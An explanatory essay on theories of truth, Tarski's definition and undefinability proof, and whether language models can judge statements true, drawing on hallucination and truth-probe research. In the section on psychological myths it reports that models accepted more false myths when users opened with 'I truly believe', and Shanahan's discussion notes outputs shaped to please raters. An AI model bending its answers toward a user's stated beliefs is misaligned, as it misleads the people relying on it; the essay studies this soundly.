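# Can a language model call something true? Theories of truth and whether AI systems can track correctness

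## What it means to call a statement true, and what a language model does

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Suppose a user asks a chatbot where Paris is, and it outputs "Paris is in France". The user then asks, "Is that true?" and the chatbot answers, "Yes".

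The answer is right, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what the model has done in giving it. Some hold that the system has only produced a likely-sounding reply, because it cannot judge a statement to be true. Others think that anyone who uses the word "true" according to its ordinary rules has called something true. Still others think it depends on whether "Paris" in the model's output refers to the city. Experimenters have looked inside the models for differences in how they process true and false sentences. Each of these positions depends on some view of what truth is, often an unstated one.

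### Using a sentence and talking about it

"Paris is in France" is about a city, while "Yes", in reply to "Is that true?", is short for "That is true", which is about something the system has just produced. Philosophers describe this as the difference between using an expression and mentioning it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), "Jim went to Paris" uses a name to talk about a man, while "'Jim' has three letters" mentions the name. Theorists disagree about exactly where to draw the line between the two, but cases like these are clear enough.

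A truth predicate is an expression, such as "is true", that speakers use to call a sentence, or what it expresses, true. Applying a truth predicate is called truth predication. For example, "That is true" is a truth predication, but "Paris is in France" is not.

In the user's question, "that" could refer to a sentence, which is a particular row of English words, or to a proposition, which is what a person says by means of a declarative sentence. A proposition can be true or false, and other words could express it just as well. A German who says "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker who says "Snow is white" have said the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) explains that, for those who believe in propositions, the proposition is what is primarily true, and a sentence is true only because it expresses a true proposition.

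The choice of what to call true matters less than one might expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) points out that all the usual candidates (sentences, propositions, beliefs, assertions) have to be meaningful before they can be true or false. A sceptic about language models can therefore argue that if a model's output has no meaning until a reader supplies some, it is neither true nor false until then.

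One principle connects the two levels of talk:

"Paris is in France" is true if and only if Paris is in France.

The T-schema is the general pattern "'p' is true if and only if p", where the left side mentions a sentence and the right side uses it. It is named after the logician Alfred Tarski, who required any adequate definition of truth to imply every instance of it. A version for propositions has instances such as "the proposition that Paris is in France is true if and only if Paris is in France". Most philosophers accept the schema in some form, but they disagree about whether there is anything more to say about truth.

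If, as the schema implies, "That is true" holds in exactly the circumstances in which Paris is in France, then the model's "Yes" gives the user no more information about Paris than repeating its original statement would. But people also use "true" for other purposes, and the philosopher P. F. Strawson stressed that they often use it to confirm or concede what someone else has said. Confirming is an act, and whether a language model performs it is an open question.

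### Why a language needs the word

The word "true" is useful because it lets a speaker endorse statements she cannot repeat. A lawyer might tell a court, "Everything in the report is true," even if the report holds hundreds of sentences and she has forgotten some of them. Without the word, she would have to go through them one by one: if the report states that the bridge opened in 1932, then the bridge opened in 1932; if the report states that the steel came from Wales, then the steel came from Wales; and so on.

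She cannot shorten this to "For every p, if the report states that p, then p", because that is not English. The final "p" stands in for a whole sentence, whereas English pronouns such as "it" stand in for nouns. The truth predicate solves this problem by letting her refer to statements. She can say "For every statement, if it is in the report, it is true", then use the T-schema to get back to claims about the bridge and the steel. Most deflationists, who hold the most modest view of truth, think people have a concept of truth only so that they can generalize in this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997). The truth predicate also lets a speaker endorse a statement that nobody has made yet, as in "The next thing Bill says will be true".

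This affects what counts as evidence about a model. Asking "Is that true?" about a sentence in plain view tests only the easiest use of the word, since a system could answer by reacting to the sentence itself and ignoring "true". A more informative test is to give the system "Everything in the report is true" and "The report states that the bridge is closed", and check whether it concludes that the bridge is closed, and whether it takes back its endorsement of the report if the bridge turns out to be open.

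### The word, the concept and the property

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primitivist Theories of Truth* distinguishes the word "true", the concept of truth and the property of being true, as philosophers who study truth commonly do. The first category also includes related words such as "correct" and the equivalents of "true" in other languages. The concept, on a standard view, is something mental that a thinker uses when, for example, she wonders whether most of the claims in an infomercial are true. The property is one that all true propositions have and no others do. The proposition that Morocco is north of Liberia has that property whether or not anyone has ever thought about it.

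There are three questions to ask about a language model: whether it uses the word "true" competently, whether it has the concept of truth, and whether its answers track what is correct. For the third question, a system tracks correctness when its answers depend on what is correct, so that they would tend to change if the facts were different. A program that printed "Yes" after every "Is that true?" would be right about Paris, but it would not track correctness, because it would print the same answer whatever the facts were.

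An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A pocket calculator tracks correctness over a large range of sums but has no word for truth. A convinced astrologer has both the word and the concept but is still wrong about how the planets affect people. It is more contentious whether someone could master the word without having the concept. If a concept is a mental entity distinct from the word, a system could imitate how people use the word without having the concept. Deflationists tend to treat the word and the concept together, which leaves much less room for such a case.

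The main theories of truth are mostly about the property of being true. According to the correspondence theory, a statement is true when it fits how the world is, so "Paris is in France" is true because of where Paris lies. Coherence theorists hold that a statement or belief is true when it belongs to a coherent system of statements or beliefs. Pragmatists explain truth through inquiry and practice. Charles Sanders Peirce thought true beliefs were those that would remain settled at the end of prolonged inquiry, and William James thought they were those that are satisfactory to believe and will not clash with later experience.

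Deflationists hold that the T-schema, or something like it, is all there is to say about truth. Political history explains why Caracas is the capital of Venezuela, and the physics of the solar system explains why the earth goes round the sun. Deflationists think these two truths have nothing further in common that makes them true.

These differences change what it would take for the model's "Yes" to count as calling a statement true. A correspondence theorist will ask how the model's word "Paris" is connected to the city. The coherence theory seems easier to apply to a system that has learned from text alone, since text contains many statements that fit together or conflict. But it is a theory about the beliefs of agents, and a sceptic will deny that the model has any. Deflationists think there is very little to truth itself, so they cannot explain a sentence's meaning by the conditions under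 which it is true, as many philosophers do. They usually explain it by how speakers use the sentence or by its role in their reasoning. That standard might be easier for a language model to meet.

### How a language model arrives at "Yes"

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). It adds a likely one to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) divides the development of a chatbot into two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the model over a corpus that often contains trillions of words, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that govern its computations) to raise the probability of the token that actually came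 next. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Pretraining doesn't compare sentences with the world, so the location of Paris influences the weights only because people who knew it wrote text that reflects it.

Post-training then turns the base model into one that answers questions. Developers train it on examples of good replies. People also rank alternative replies, and further training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. Rankers who know some geography will mark down "Paris is in Spain", so correctness affects this training, but only through what the rankers believe. For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the rankers with a program that compares the final answer with a known result or runs the code, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. The most advanced models also learn in post-training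 to write out long reasoning before they answer.

The fact that a system was built to predict tokens does not show that it cannot judge anything. Millière and Buckner call the argument that it can only predict tokens the redescription fallacy. That argument leaves out post-training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Rejecting the argument, however, gives no positive reason to think that the "Yes" expresses a judgement.

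A language model computes internal states as it turns incoming tokens into output probabilities. It has many layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for each position in the text, using the other tokens to revise the previous layer's list. This lets the model connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". Researchers can record these lists, and can overwrite them to see how the output changes. Some have trained simple classifiers, called truth probes, to tell true statements from false ones using only these numbers.

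### Plausible and true

The plausibility of a text is how likely it is, given a model's training texts. Plausible text is often true, because people usually write "Paris is in France" and rarely "Paris is in Spain". But a plausible text can be false, or a true one implausible, in several ways.

One source of error in language models is facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. Each reply had the same form as a correct one. More generally, plausible strings include both valid ones and errors, and a string's form may give no clue to which it is.

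The proof relies on the fact that a model that generates text can also classify it, if a string counts as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Producing only valid text is therefore at least as hard as telling valid text from errors. According to the theorem, the error rate in generation is at least roughly twice the error rate in classification. Birthdays follow no rule that a model could learn, so classification fails on any date the model has not picked up from its training text. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The result does not cover some systems, such as a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know".

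Low probability does not prove that a statement is false either. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that language models' predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from merely improbable ones.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that small models trained on a mixture of correct and false solutions to problems favoured the correct ones only when the false ones were inconsistent with one another. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights assigned 59 per cent of the probability to the correct completion and 41 per cent to all the errors combined. When the false solutions all followed one coherent rule, the preference disappeared. The score for correct answers was then between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent across the model sizes, where 50 would mean indifference. The paper draws no conclusion from the shortfall.

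Popular myths are false, but people repeat them consistently. Anyone who has read enough popular English can complete "We only use 10% of our" with "brains" without knowing any neurology. The resulting sentence is highly plausible but false. Base models copy such errors from their training text, as Kalai and colleagues note, and post-training removes some of them.

In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) gave the brain myth and 49 others to four chat models and told them to begin each answer with "True" or "False". Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model each accepted 8 per cent of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22 per cent and GPT-4o accepted 24 per cent. The researchers compared these figures with human results of 63 and 51 per cent. So these models did not simply accept statements because they were familiar. However, all fifty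 statements counted as false, so a model that habitually answered "False" to well-known slogans would have earned a perfect score.

Models also generally accepted more myths when the user's message began "I truly believe", and fewer when it began "I'm very sceptical of". When the researchers supplied a model-written passage defending each myth, Llama 3.3 accepted 65 per cent of the myths, while Llama 4 accepted only 4 per cent. Koopman and Zuccon could not determine why the models did better than people under neutral wording. Perhaps the training text contained more refutations of these myths than endorsements, but most developers do not disclose their training data.

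## Tarski's definition of truth and its limits

Koopman and Zuccon could mark the models' answers without defining truth, because they already knew that the myths were false. A definition matters more when we ask what it would take for a machine to call something true. The most exact one comes from Tarski, who published it in Polish in 1933. He showed how to define "true" for formal languages, which have explicit rules of grammar, rather than for English. He also proved that a rich enough language cannot define its own truth predicate. This proof applies to machines no more than to people.

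### Truth for a very small language

Suppose a language has two names, "Paris" and "Oslo", and two predicates, "is in France" and "is on the coast". It also has the words "not", "and" and "every", and a variable, x, which works like a pronoun. Its speakers use it to talk about only three cities, Paris, Oslo and Marseille, but it has no name for Marseille.

This language has infinitely many sentences, since a speaker can always put another "not" in front of one. Nobody could finish a list of the true ones. Tarski's method deals with them all in a few clauses, starting with the names:

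- "Paris" refers to Paris, and "Oslo" refers to Oslo.

The next clauses use a relation that Tarski called satisfaction, which holds between a thing and an expression with a gap in it. Oslo satisfies "x is on the coast", for example, because Oslo is on the coast. In the clauses below, F and G stand for any expressions of the language, with or without an x:

1. A city satisfies "x is in France" if and only if it is in France, and it satisfies "x is on the coast" if and only if it is on the coast.
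2. If an expression has a name in place of x, as in "Paris is in France", only the city that the name refers to matters. Every city satisfies the expression if Paris is in France, and otherwise none does.
3. A city satisfies "not F" if and only if it does not satisfy F.
4. A city satisfies "F and G" if and only if it satisfies F and it satisfies G.
5. A city satisfies "every x: F" if and only if every city satisfies F.
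6. A sentence is true if and only if every city satisfies it.

The sentence "every x: not (x is in France and x is on the coast)" amounts to "No French city is on the coast". By clause 5, it is true if and only if all three cities satisfy the part after the colon. Paris is in France but not on the coast, so it does not satisfy the "and" expression (clause 4) and therefore satisfies the "not" expression (clause 3). Oslo is on the coast but not in France, so it satisfies the "not" expression too. Marseille is in France and on the coast, so it does not satisfy the "not" expression, and the sentence is false.

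The Marseille example also shows why Tarski needed satisfaction. He could not define the truth of every long sentence by the truth of its parts, because a part such as "x is in France" is neither true nor false until x is assigned a value. Substituting names for x does not solve the problem, because both available names give true sentences here even though the general sentence is false.

Tarski's own definition works the same way on a larger scale. Formal languages have an unlimited supply of variables, so he defined satisfaction for infinite sequences of objects, with one object for each variable (*Alfred Tarski*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006).

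The clauses contain the words "not", "and" and "every", which might make the definition look circular. Tarski (1944) answered a version of this objection in *The Semantic Conception of Truth*. A definition of "true" is circular only if it contains "true" or a word defined using "true", and logicians do not need "true" to define "and".

More importantly, the clauses contain no geographical information. On their own they imply only that the example sentence is true if and only if no city is both in France and on the coast, so someone still has to check a map to find out whether it is true. Tarski accepted that his definition gives no general test for whether a sentence is true, and he pointed out that many respectable concepts in mathematics and physics also lack one.

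### Convention T and the need for a richer language

Tarski's test for whether a definition of truth is right, which he named Convention T, has two parts. The definition must imply every instance of the T-schema for the language it covers, and it must imply that only sentences of that language are true. If the definition is written in a different language from the sentences it covers, the right-hand side of each instance is a translation of the sentence on the left. For example, "Oslo ligger ved kysten" is true if and only if Oslo is on the coast.

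Any two definitions that meet this standard agree on which sentences are true. Both count "Oslo is on the coast" as true if and only if Oslo is on the coast, so they agree on that sentence, and the same goes for every other.

The small language is the object language, the one under discussion. The clauses are in English, which serves as the metalanguage, the one used for the discussion. Tarski insisted on keeping the two apart because of the liar paradox. Let L be the name of this sentence:

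Sentence L is not true.

The T-schema implies that "Sentence L is not true" is true if and only if sentence L is not true. But "Sentence L is not true" is sentence L, so sentence L is true if and only if it is not true, which is a contradiction.

Tarski traced the contradiction to two assumptions, that the ordinary laws of logic hold and that the language is "semantically closed". A semantically closed language has names for its own sentences, has a word "true" that applies to them, and allows its speakers to assert all instances of the T-schema. He was unwilling to change logic, so he gave up closed languages. In his scheme, "true" for a given language belongs to a metalanguage, "true" for that metalanguage belongs to a further one, and so on.

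The metalanguage must include the object language or a translation of it, and have a name for each of the object language's sentences. It must also be what Tarski called "essentially richer" in its logic. In the languages he had in mind, this meant having variables for a higher type of object, such as sets of the things that the object language's variables stand for.

### Why a language cannot define its own truth

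Tarski could have left this as a sensible precaution, but he proved that there is no alternative. The proof is easiest to follow for the language of arithmetic, in which people talk about the whole numbers using "plus", "times", "equals" and the usual logical words. This language has no names for sentences. But a logician can give every formula a code number, and then facts about formulas turn into facts about numbers. The proof goes by contradiction:

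1. Suppose there is an arithmetical formula True(x) that meets Convention T, so that it holds of the code number of a sentence exactly when that sentence is true.
2. Take the formula with code number n, and put the number n in place of its variable. The result is a sentence, which has a code number of its own. Call that number d(n). Arithmetic can express this operation.
3. "Not True(d(x))" is then also a formula of arithmetic, so it has a code number. Call it k.
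4. Put k in place of x. The result is the sentence "not True(d(k))". Call it G.
5. By step 2, d(k) is the code number of the sentence that results from putting k into formula k. That sentence is G. So G holds if and only if True does not hold of G's code number.
6. By the T-schema, True holds of G's code number if and only if G holds. This contradicts step 5, so no such formula exists.

G plays the role of the liar sentence, but it is an ordinary statement about numbers, so no one can dismiss it as a trick with the words "this sentence". For any attempted definition, the argument produces a specific instance of the T-schema that the definition gets wrong.

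The proof assumes that the language can describe its own sentences and the operation of substituting into them, has "not", and obeys ordinary logic. It also assumes that the truth predicate belongs to the language itself and applies to all of the language's sentences, and that every instance of the T-schema holds for it. If any of these assumptions fails, truth may be definable. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* describes how Azriel Levy defined truth within set theory for one limited class of its sentences after another. Every sentence of set theory is equivalent to one in some such class, but no single definition covers them all. Saul Kripke later gave a language its own truth predicate by leaving sentences such as the liar neither true nor false.

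### What the definition leaves open

Tarski's clauses list what each name refers to and what each predicate applies to, but they don't explain why "Paris" refers to Paris. Hartry Field's *Tarski's Theory of Truth* (1972) argues that this is a serious gap. As a physicalist, Field holds that physical facts ultimately explain all others, including facts about meaning. In Field's view, Tarski had explained truth in terms of reference, which was a real achievement, but had not explained reference at all.

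Field compared reference with valence, the number that chemists use to work out how an element combines with others. A nineteenth-century chemist could have "defined" valence by listing its value for each element, such as +1 for potassium and −2 for sulphur. The list would have been correct, but explaining how valence relates to the rest of physics took a theory of the structure of atoms. Field added that if a list were enough, one could show that witchcraft is compatible with physics by listing every witch together with her victims.

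Tarski's definition doesn't explain what makes a name refer to a particular thing, and Field hoped that a causal theory would. On such a theory, people today refer to Cicero by "Cicero" because a chain of speakers passed the name down from those who knew him. Historians dispute whether Tarski wanted the kind of reduction that Field asked for. Even if he did not, the gap matters for language models. Anyone can treat a chatbot's output as English and apply Tarski's clauses to it, which makes "Paris is in France" true. But that person has supplied the clause that links "Paris" to the city. The definition doesn't settle whether the model's own use of the word has any link with the city.

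In *Truth and Meaning*, Donald Davidson (1967) used the same clauses to explain how people who have learned a limited vocabulary can understand an unlimited number of new sentences. He proposed that a theory of meaning for a language should take the form of a Tarskian definition of truth, since the clauses show how each word contributes to the conditions under which a sentence is true. Davidson therefore took truth for granted in order to explain meaning, whereas Tarski had defined truth by assuming that the meanings of the sentences were already known.

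An obvious objection is that the statement "'Snow is white' is true if and only if grass is green" is correct, because both halves are true, but does not give the meaning of "Snow is white". Davidson replied that a theory has to be right about every sentence and has to derive its results from how sentences are built. Suppose a theory produced the statement about grass by making "snow" refer to grass and "is white" apply to green things. It would then imply that "Snow is frozen water" is true if and only if grass is frozen water, which any speaker could reject.

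Davidson regarded a Tarski-style theory of truth for a language as an empirical theory, which researchers test against what speakers of the language count as correct. He also thought that knowing what it is for any sentence of a language to be true amounts, in one good sense, to understanding the language. If he was right, a model that understands English must have the concept of truth, so the dispute over whether models have that concept becomes a dispute over whether they understand language.

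Correspondence theorists and deflationists both claim Tarski as an ally. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth*, most philosophers read his theory as a version of the correspondence theory. Tarski said he wanted to capture Aristotle's idea that to say of what is that it is, is true. His definition also makes the truth of a sentence depend on which things its words refer to and what those things are like. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this lets correspondence theorists do without "facts" as a special kind of entity that true sentences match.

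Deflationists appeal to Convention T, which counts a definition of truth as adequate if it implies all the instances of the T-schema. They see no reason to look for anything deeper. They think "'Paris' refers to Paris" is as trivial as it looks, and that the explanation Field asked for is unnecessary.

Tarski's formal work is compatible with rival accounts of truth. Tarski thought that realists and idealists could both accept his definition without giving up their other views. Someone who thinks that truth is only what people could in principle verify can also accept the T-schema. So a theorist who says that a machine "satisfies Tarski's definition" has not said whether the machine's words need a causal link to the world.

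Tarski also mentioned a survey that bears on how to test for the concept of truth. Only 15 per cent of the people questioned agreed that "true" meant "agreeing with reality", but 90 per cent accepted the T-schema when it was applied to a plain sentence about snow. He concluded that researchers learn little by asking untrained people for a philosophical account of truth, but a good deal by asking them whether "it is snowing" could be true when it is not snowing. A chatbot, by contrast, may be able to recite the correspondence theory perfectly because its training text includes plenty of philosophy, so its recital is poor evidence of how it uses the word "true".

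### What undefinability implies for machines

Tarski's theorem doesn't stop a machine from applying "true" correctly to a limited language. A programmer could turn the six clauses above into a few lines of code, add a table of facts about the three cities, and have a program that correctly classified every sentence of the small language, even though there are infinitely many. Some languages for which this is possible are not trivial. Tarski found a procedure that determines whether any given sentence in an elementary language about the real numbers is true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts.

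There is no such procedure for whole numbers, because no program can generate all the truths of arithmetic without also generating a falsehood. For any list of sentences that a program can generate, some arithmetical formula picks out the code numbers of exactly those sentences. By Tarski's theorem, no arithmetical formula picks out the code numbers of exactly the truths of arithmetic. Likewise, a proof system with fixed axioms and rules misses some of these truths if everything it proves is true.

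Tarski's theorem applies equally to a machine and to a person who follows fixed rules with pencil and paper. To use it against machines alone, a critic would have to show that people escape one of its assumptions and machines cannot. One suggestion is that people can always move to a richer language and discuss the old one from there. A program can do this too if its designers give it the richer language, and a chatbot that has learned to discuss logic in English can already describe Tarski's hierarchy.

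Another suggestion is that English is too loose for the theorem to apply. Tarski had some sympathy with this. Everyday language has no exact rules about what counts as a sentence or which sentences a speaker may assert, so he thought that the question of whether it is consistent had no exact meaning. He would only guess that a precise language as close as possible to everyday speech would be inconsistent. But chatbots write in the same loose English as people, so if the looseness exempts people from the theorem, it exempts chatbots too.

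The theorem is also about defining truth, which is different from having the concept. People used the word "true" for thousands of years before Tarski, though none of them could have given a definition that met Convention T. If people can have the concept without being able to define it for their whole language, the lack of a definition does not show that a model lacks the concept.

### The argument that every model must make mistakes

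A related argument appears in debates about hallucination, where language models produce false but plausible statements. Like Tarski's proof, it is a diagonal argument, a way to construct a counterexample to whatever someone proposes.

The simplest version concerns a single model that always gives an answer. The task defines the correct answer to each question as the model's answer with the word "not" added at the end, so the model gets every question wrong.

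A stronger version covers many models at once. Suppose a program can list them as M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, and number all the possible questions in the same way. For question n, let the correct answer be the first string of text that none of the models from M₀ to Mₙ gives in reply. M₅₀, for example, is then wrong about every question from number 50 onwards, and every other model on the list also makes infinitely many mistakes. Retraining does not help, because the list can include every later version of each model. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli built their 2024 paper *Hallucination is Inevitable* on an argument of this kind.

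The mathematics is sound, but it explains very few of the errors people encounter. The "correct" answers in the task have nothing to do with history, medicine or anything else users ask about, and are correct only because the listed models do not give them. A program outside the list can answer every question correctly by running the listed models and picking a string that none of them gives.

The diagonal argument rules out a model that is right about every task a computer could perform. A system that never errs on a particular subject, such as the capitals of the world, is still easy to build. The argument does not explain why DeepSeek-V3 got Adam Kalai's birthday wrong. The statistical theorem of Kalai and colleagues is about ordinary facts of that kind. Their theorem exempts a system that says "I don't know", but in the diagonal task that reply would be another wrong answer.

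### Replacing truth with probability

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to approximate what Tarski had ruled out. They worked on it at a workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the safety of advanced AI. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

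The idea is to give sentences probabilities in place of truth values. Let P assign a probability to every sentence of a language, including sentences about P itself. P must be coherent, which implies, for example, that logically equivalent sentences get the same probability and that a sentence and its negation get probabilities that add up to 1. In place of the T-schema, the researchers used a reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

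if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If P assigns a sentence a probability strictly between two bounds, it assigns probability 1 to the statement that the sentence's probability lies strictly between those bounds. The researchers proved that a coherent P with this property exists.

To see how it avoids the paradox, take a sentence H that is equivalent to "P(H) < ½":

- Suppose P(H) is less than ½. By the reflection principle, P is certain that P(H) < ½. But that is equivalent to H, so P(H) = 1, which contradicts the supposition.
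- Suppose P(H) is more than ½. Then P is certain that P(H) > ½, so it gives "P(H) < ½" a probability of 0. That makes P(H) = 0, another contradiction.
- So P(H) is exactly ½. P is certain that P(H) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and between any closer pair of bounds around ½, but it gives only even odds to P(H) being below ½.

The last case is consistent only because the principle never requires P to assign probability 1 to a statement that gives an exact value. If P assigned probability 1 to "P(H) = ½", it would have to assign probability 0 to "P(H) < ½", and the contradiction would return.

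Because P has only approximate information about its own probabilities, it can assign probability 1 to a false statement about them. Let G be equivalent to "P(G) < 1", the closest analogue here to the liar sentence. If P(G) were below 1, P would assign probability 1 to "P(G) < 1" and therefore to G, which is a contradiction, so P(G) must be 1. But then P also assigns probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", which is false. The principle guarantees that this error is smaller than any positive number, since P also assigns probability 1 to "P(G) > 0.999", "P(G) > 0.9999", and so on.

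MIRI suggested that this might be the first definition of truth expressive enough for a system to use to reason about itself. That goes a little beyond the theorem, which shows that a suitable P exists but gives no way to compute it. The probabilities that a language model computes also shouldn't be identified with P, because predicting tokens doesn't guarantee that two equivalent sentences will get the same probability. The theorem does show that a system can have beliefs about its own beliefs without contradiction, provided that it tolerates some imprecision about them.

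### Letting a language model supply the basic facts

The program for the small language needed a table of facts about cities. Nobody can write such a table for everything that people talk about, but language models contain a great deal of information. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neuro-symbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, proposed using a model in place of the table. The model assigns truth values to basic sentences, such as "Oslo is on the coast", and the rules of a formal logic determine the values of longer sentences that contain "not", "and", "or" and "every".

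The system asks the model whether it can verify each basic sentence and whether it can refute it. There are usually four outcomes: verified only, refuted only, both, or neither. In one example, a model could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered it. The logic keeps both verdicts. It swaps the two verdicts for F to get the values for "not F". "F and G" counts as verified if both parts are verified, and as refuted if either part is refuted. The system also stores each verdict so that a basic sentence keeps the same value throughout an argument.

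In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a single sentence that the model both verified and refuted would make the whole system useless. The researchers therefore chose a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, on 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two collections of factual questions. The models both verified and refuted about 30 per cent of the answers, so the system needed a logic that could tolerate contradictions. The larger models neither verified nor refuted about another 11 per cent.

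When the larger models gave a clear verdict under the two-question method, they scored 0.70 on one collection and 0.74 on the other, where 1 is perfect. The same models scored 0.63 and 0.66 when asked directly whether each answer was true or false. But the two-question method gave a clear verdict on only about 59 per cent of the items, while the direct method covered them all, so part or all of the gain may come from leaving out the harder questions. These models are also well behind the best of 2026, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current one would do.

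Allen and colleagues proved that their logic stays sound and complete when a language model supplies the basic values. Soundness means that anything the rules can derive follows from the premises, and completeness means that the rules can derive everything that follows. These guarantees are about inference, so they would hold even if the model answered at random, as long as the system stored its answers. The researchers have tested only the verdicts on basic sentences and have not yet built the full reasoner.

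Under Tarski's first clause for the small language, the truth of "Paris is in France" depends on where Paris is, but in the new system it depends on what the language model outputs when asked. If the model verifies "Oslo is in France" and fails to refute it, the system will treat the sentence as true and draw valid inferences from it, although Oslo is in Norway. Such a system meets Convention T only to the extent that the model's verdicts match the facts.

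## The claim that language models deal only in plausibility

Some sceptics think that language models deal only in plausibility. In their view, a model makes no judgement about where Oslo is, whether it calls "Oslo is in France" true or false. One of their arguments concerns what training rewards, another concerns what models can represent, and a third compares models to people who talk without caring whether they are right. The arguments are separate, so an answer to one may not answer the others.

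### What training rewards

Murray Shanahan gave an early version of the argument from training in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), which compares three prompts. A model will probably continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". Armstrong's walk is a fact about the real world, Frodo's return is a fact about a fictional one, and "little star" is how a nursery rhyme goes. But in all three cases the model outputs words that are likely to come next.

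Someone can know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" is not a statement that anyone could know to be true. Shanahan concludes that a model could likewise register that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" without knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

In full, the argument is:

1. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token in text that people wrote.
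2. A correct prediction earns the same reward whether the text is true or false.
3. So training does not make a model sensitive to truth.
4. A system that is not sensitive to truth cannot judge a statement to be true.
5. So a language model cannot judge a statement to be true.

Shanahan makes this claim about the "bare-bones" model, meaning the network alone, without chat software or search tools. Shanahan writes that its internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of what it predicts.

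The argument's weak point is its inference from what training rewards to what training produces. Natural selection rewards animals for leaving offspring, not for being right, yet it produced animals that can tell where a predator is. An objective determines what counts as success, but not what a system must contain to succeed. If a text contains "4,817 + 2,655 =", the next number is usually 7,472. There are far too many such sums to memorize, so a model that can add will predict text better than one that cannot, even though addition is not part of the objective. This is why Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to infer a model's abilities from its training objective.

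An experiment with the board game Othello shows the same thing inside a network. As Millière and Buckner recount, researchers trained a network of the type used in language models only on transcripts of moves, which list squares such as e4 and never show the board. Using simple classifiers, the researchers could recover the position of the pieces from the network's internal states. When they altered those states to encode a different piece on one square, the network's next move was legal on the altered board. So training on moves alone had produced a representation of the board, and the network used it to choose moves. Later work suggests, though, that the network relies on many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than on one consistent model of the game.

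Othello is an easier case than ordinary text because the position on the board constrains every move. Facts constrain what people write much more loosely, and whole populations can repeat the same mistake. Learning to predict text therefore pushes a model to represent people's beliefs as well as the facts, since both shape what people write. This may explain why the small models preferred correct solutions only when the errors were inconsistent with one another. A model can learn to represent truth even if its training objective doesn't mention it, but it isn't guaranteed to.

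Post-training also complicates the claim that models learn only from prediction. Shanahan thinks it changes little. Suppose a model has to complete "Boris Frump is a", where Frump is an invented politician whom half the country loves and half hates. Before post-training, the model outputs whatever is likely. Afterwards, it outputs whatever is likely and would also please the raters, perhaps "a well-known politician". This is a fair description of training on human approval, but it doesn't fit the training in mathematics and programming in which a program, rather than a rater, checks the answers.

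Shanahan's own thought experiment also counts against the argument. In it, a vast number of raters start with a network that outputs random tokens and reward any output that looks slightly more like language. After an immense time, they would have a model comparable to one that had learned by prediction. Shanahan concludes that the finished model matters more than the process that made it. If so, citing the process cannot settle what the model represents.

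Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, has since rejected the reading on which a chatbot is "just" a predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" applies most naturally to creatures that can find things out. A person asked whether the pot over there is full of water can walk over and look, but a simple chatbot cannot. The word becomes more apt as a system gains the ability to take in images, retrieve web pages, run code or move a robot. This is a better argument than the one from training, but it supports a weaker conclusion, since many chatbots can now do some of these things.

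To refute the argument from training, researchers would need to take a model trained only on prediction and find an internal state that correlates with the truth of statements even where popular opinion is wrong. They would also need to show that changing that state changes the model's answers. If every candidate state followed popular opinion instead, the sceptic's conclusion would gain support, though the training objective alone would still not prove it.

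### Tokens and propositions

A critic can accept all this and still think that language models represent the wrong kind of thing. Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, develops a remark by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said of neural networks that "there's nothing in there corresponding to a proposition". Mácha, a philosopher at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, separates two difficulties:

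- **The truth representation problem:** models represent the meanings of tokens, but truth belongs to propositions. A model may have a representation of "Paris" and one of "France", but neither of these is true or false.
- **The truth source problem:** nothing in a model's input reliably marks which statements are true. Training text contains errors, users can be mistaken or dishonest, and search results vary in quality.

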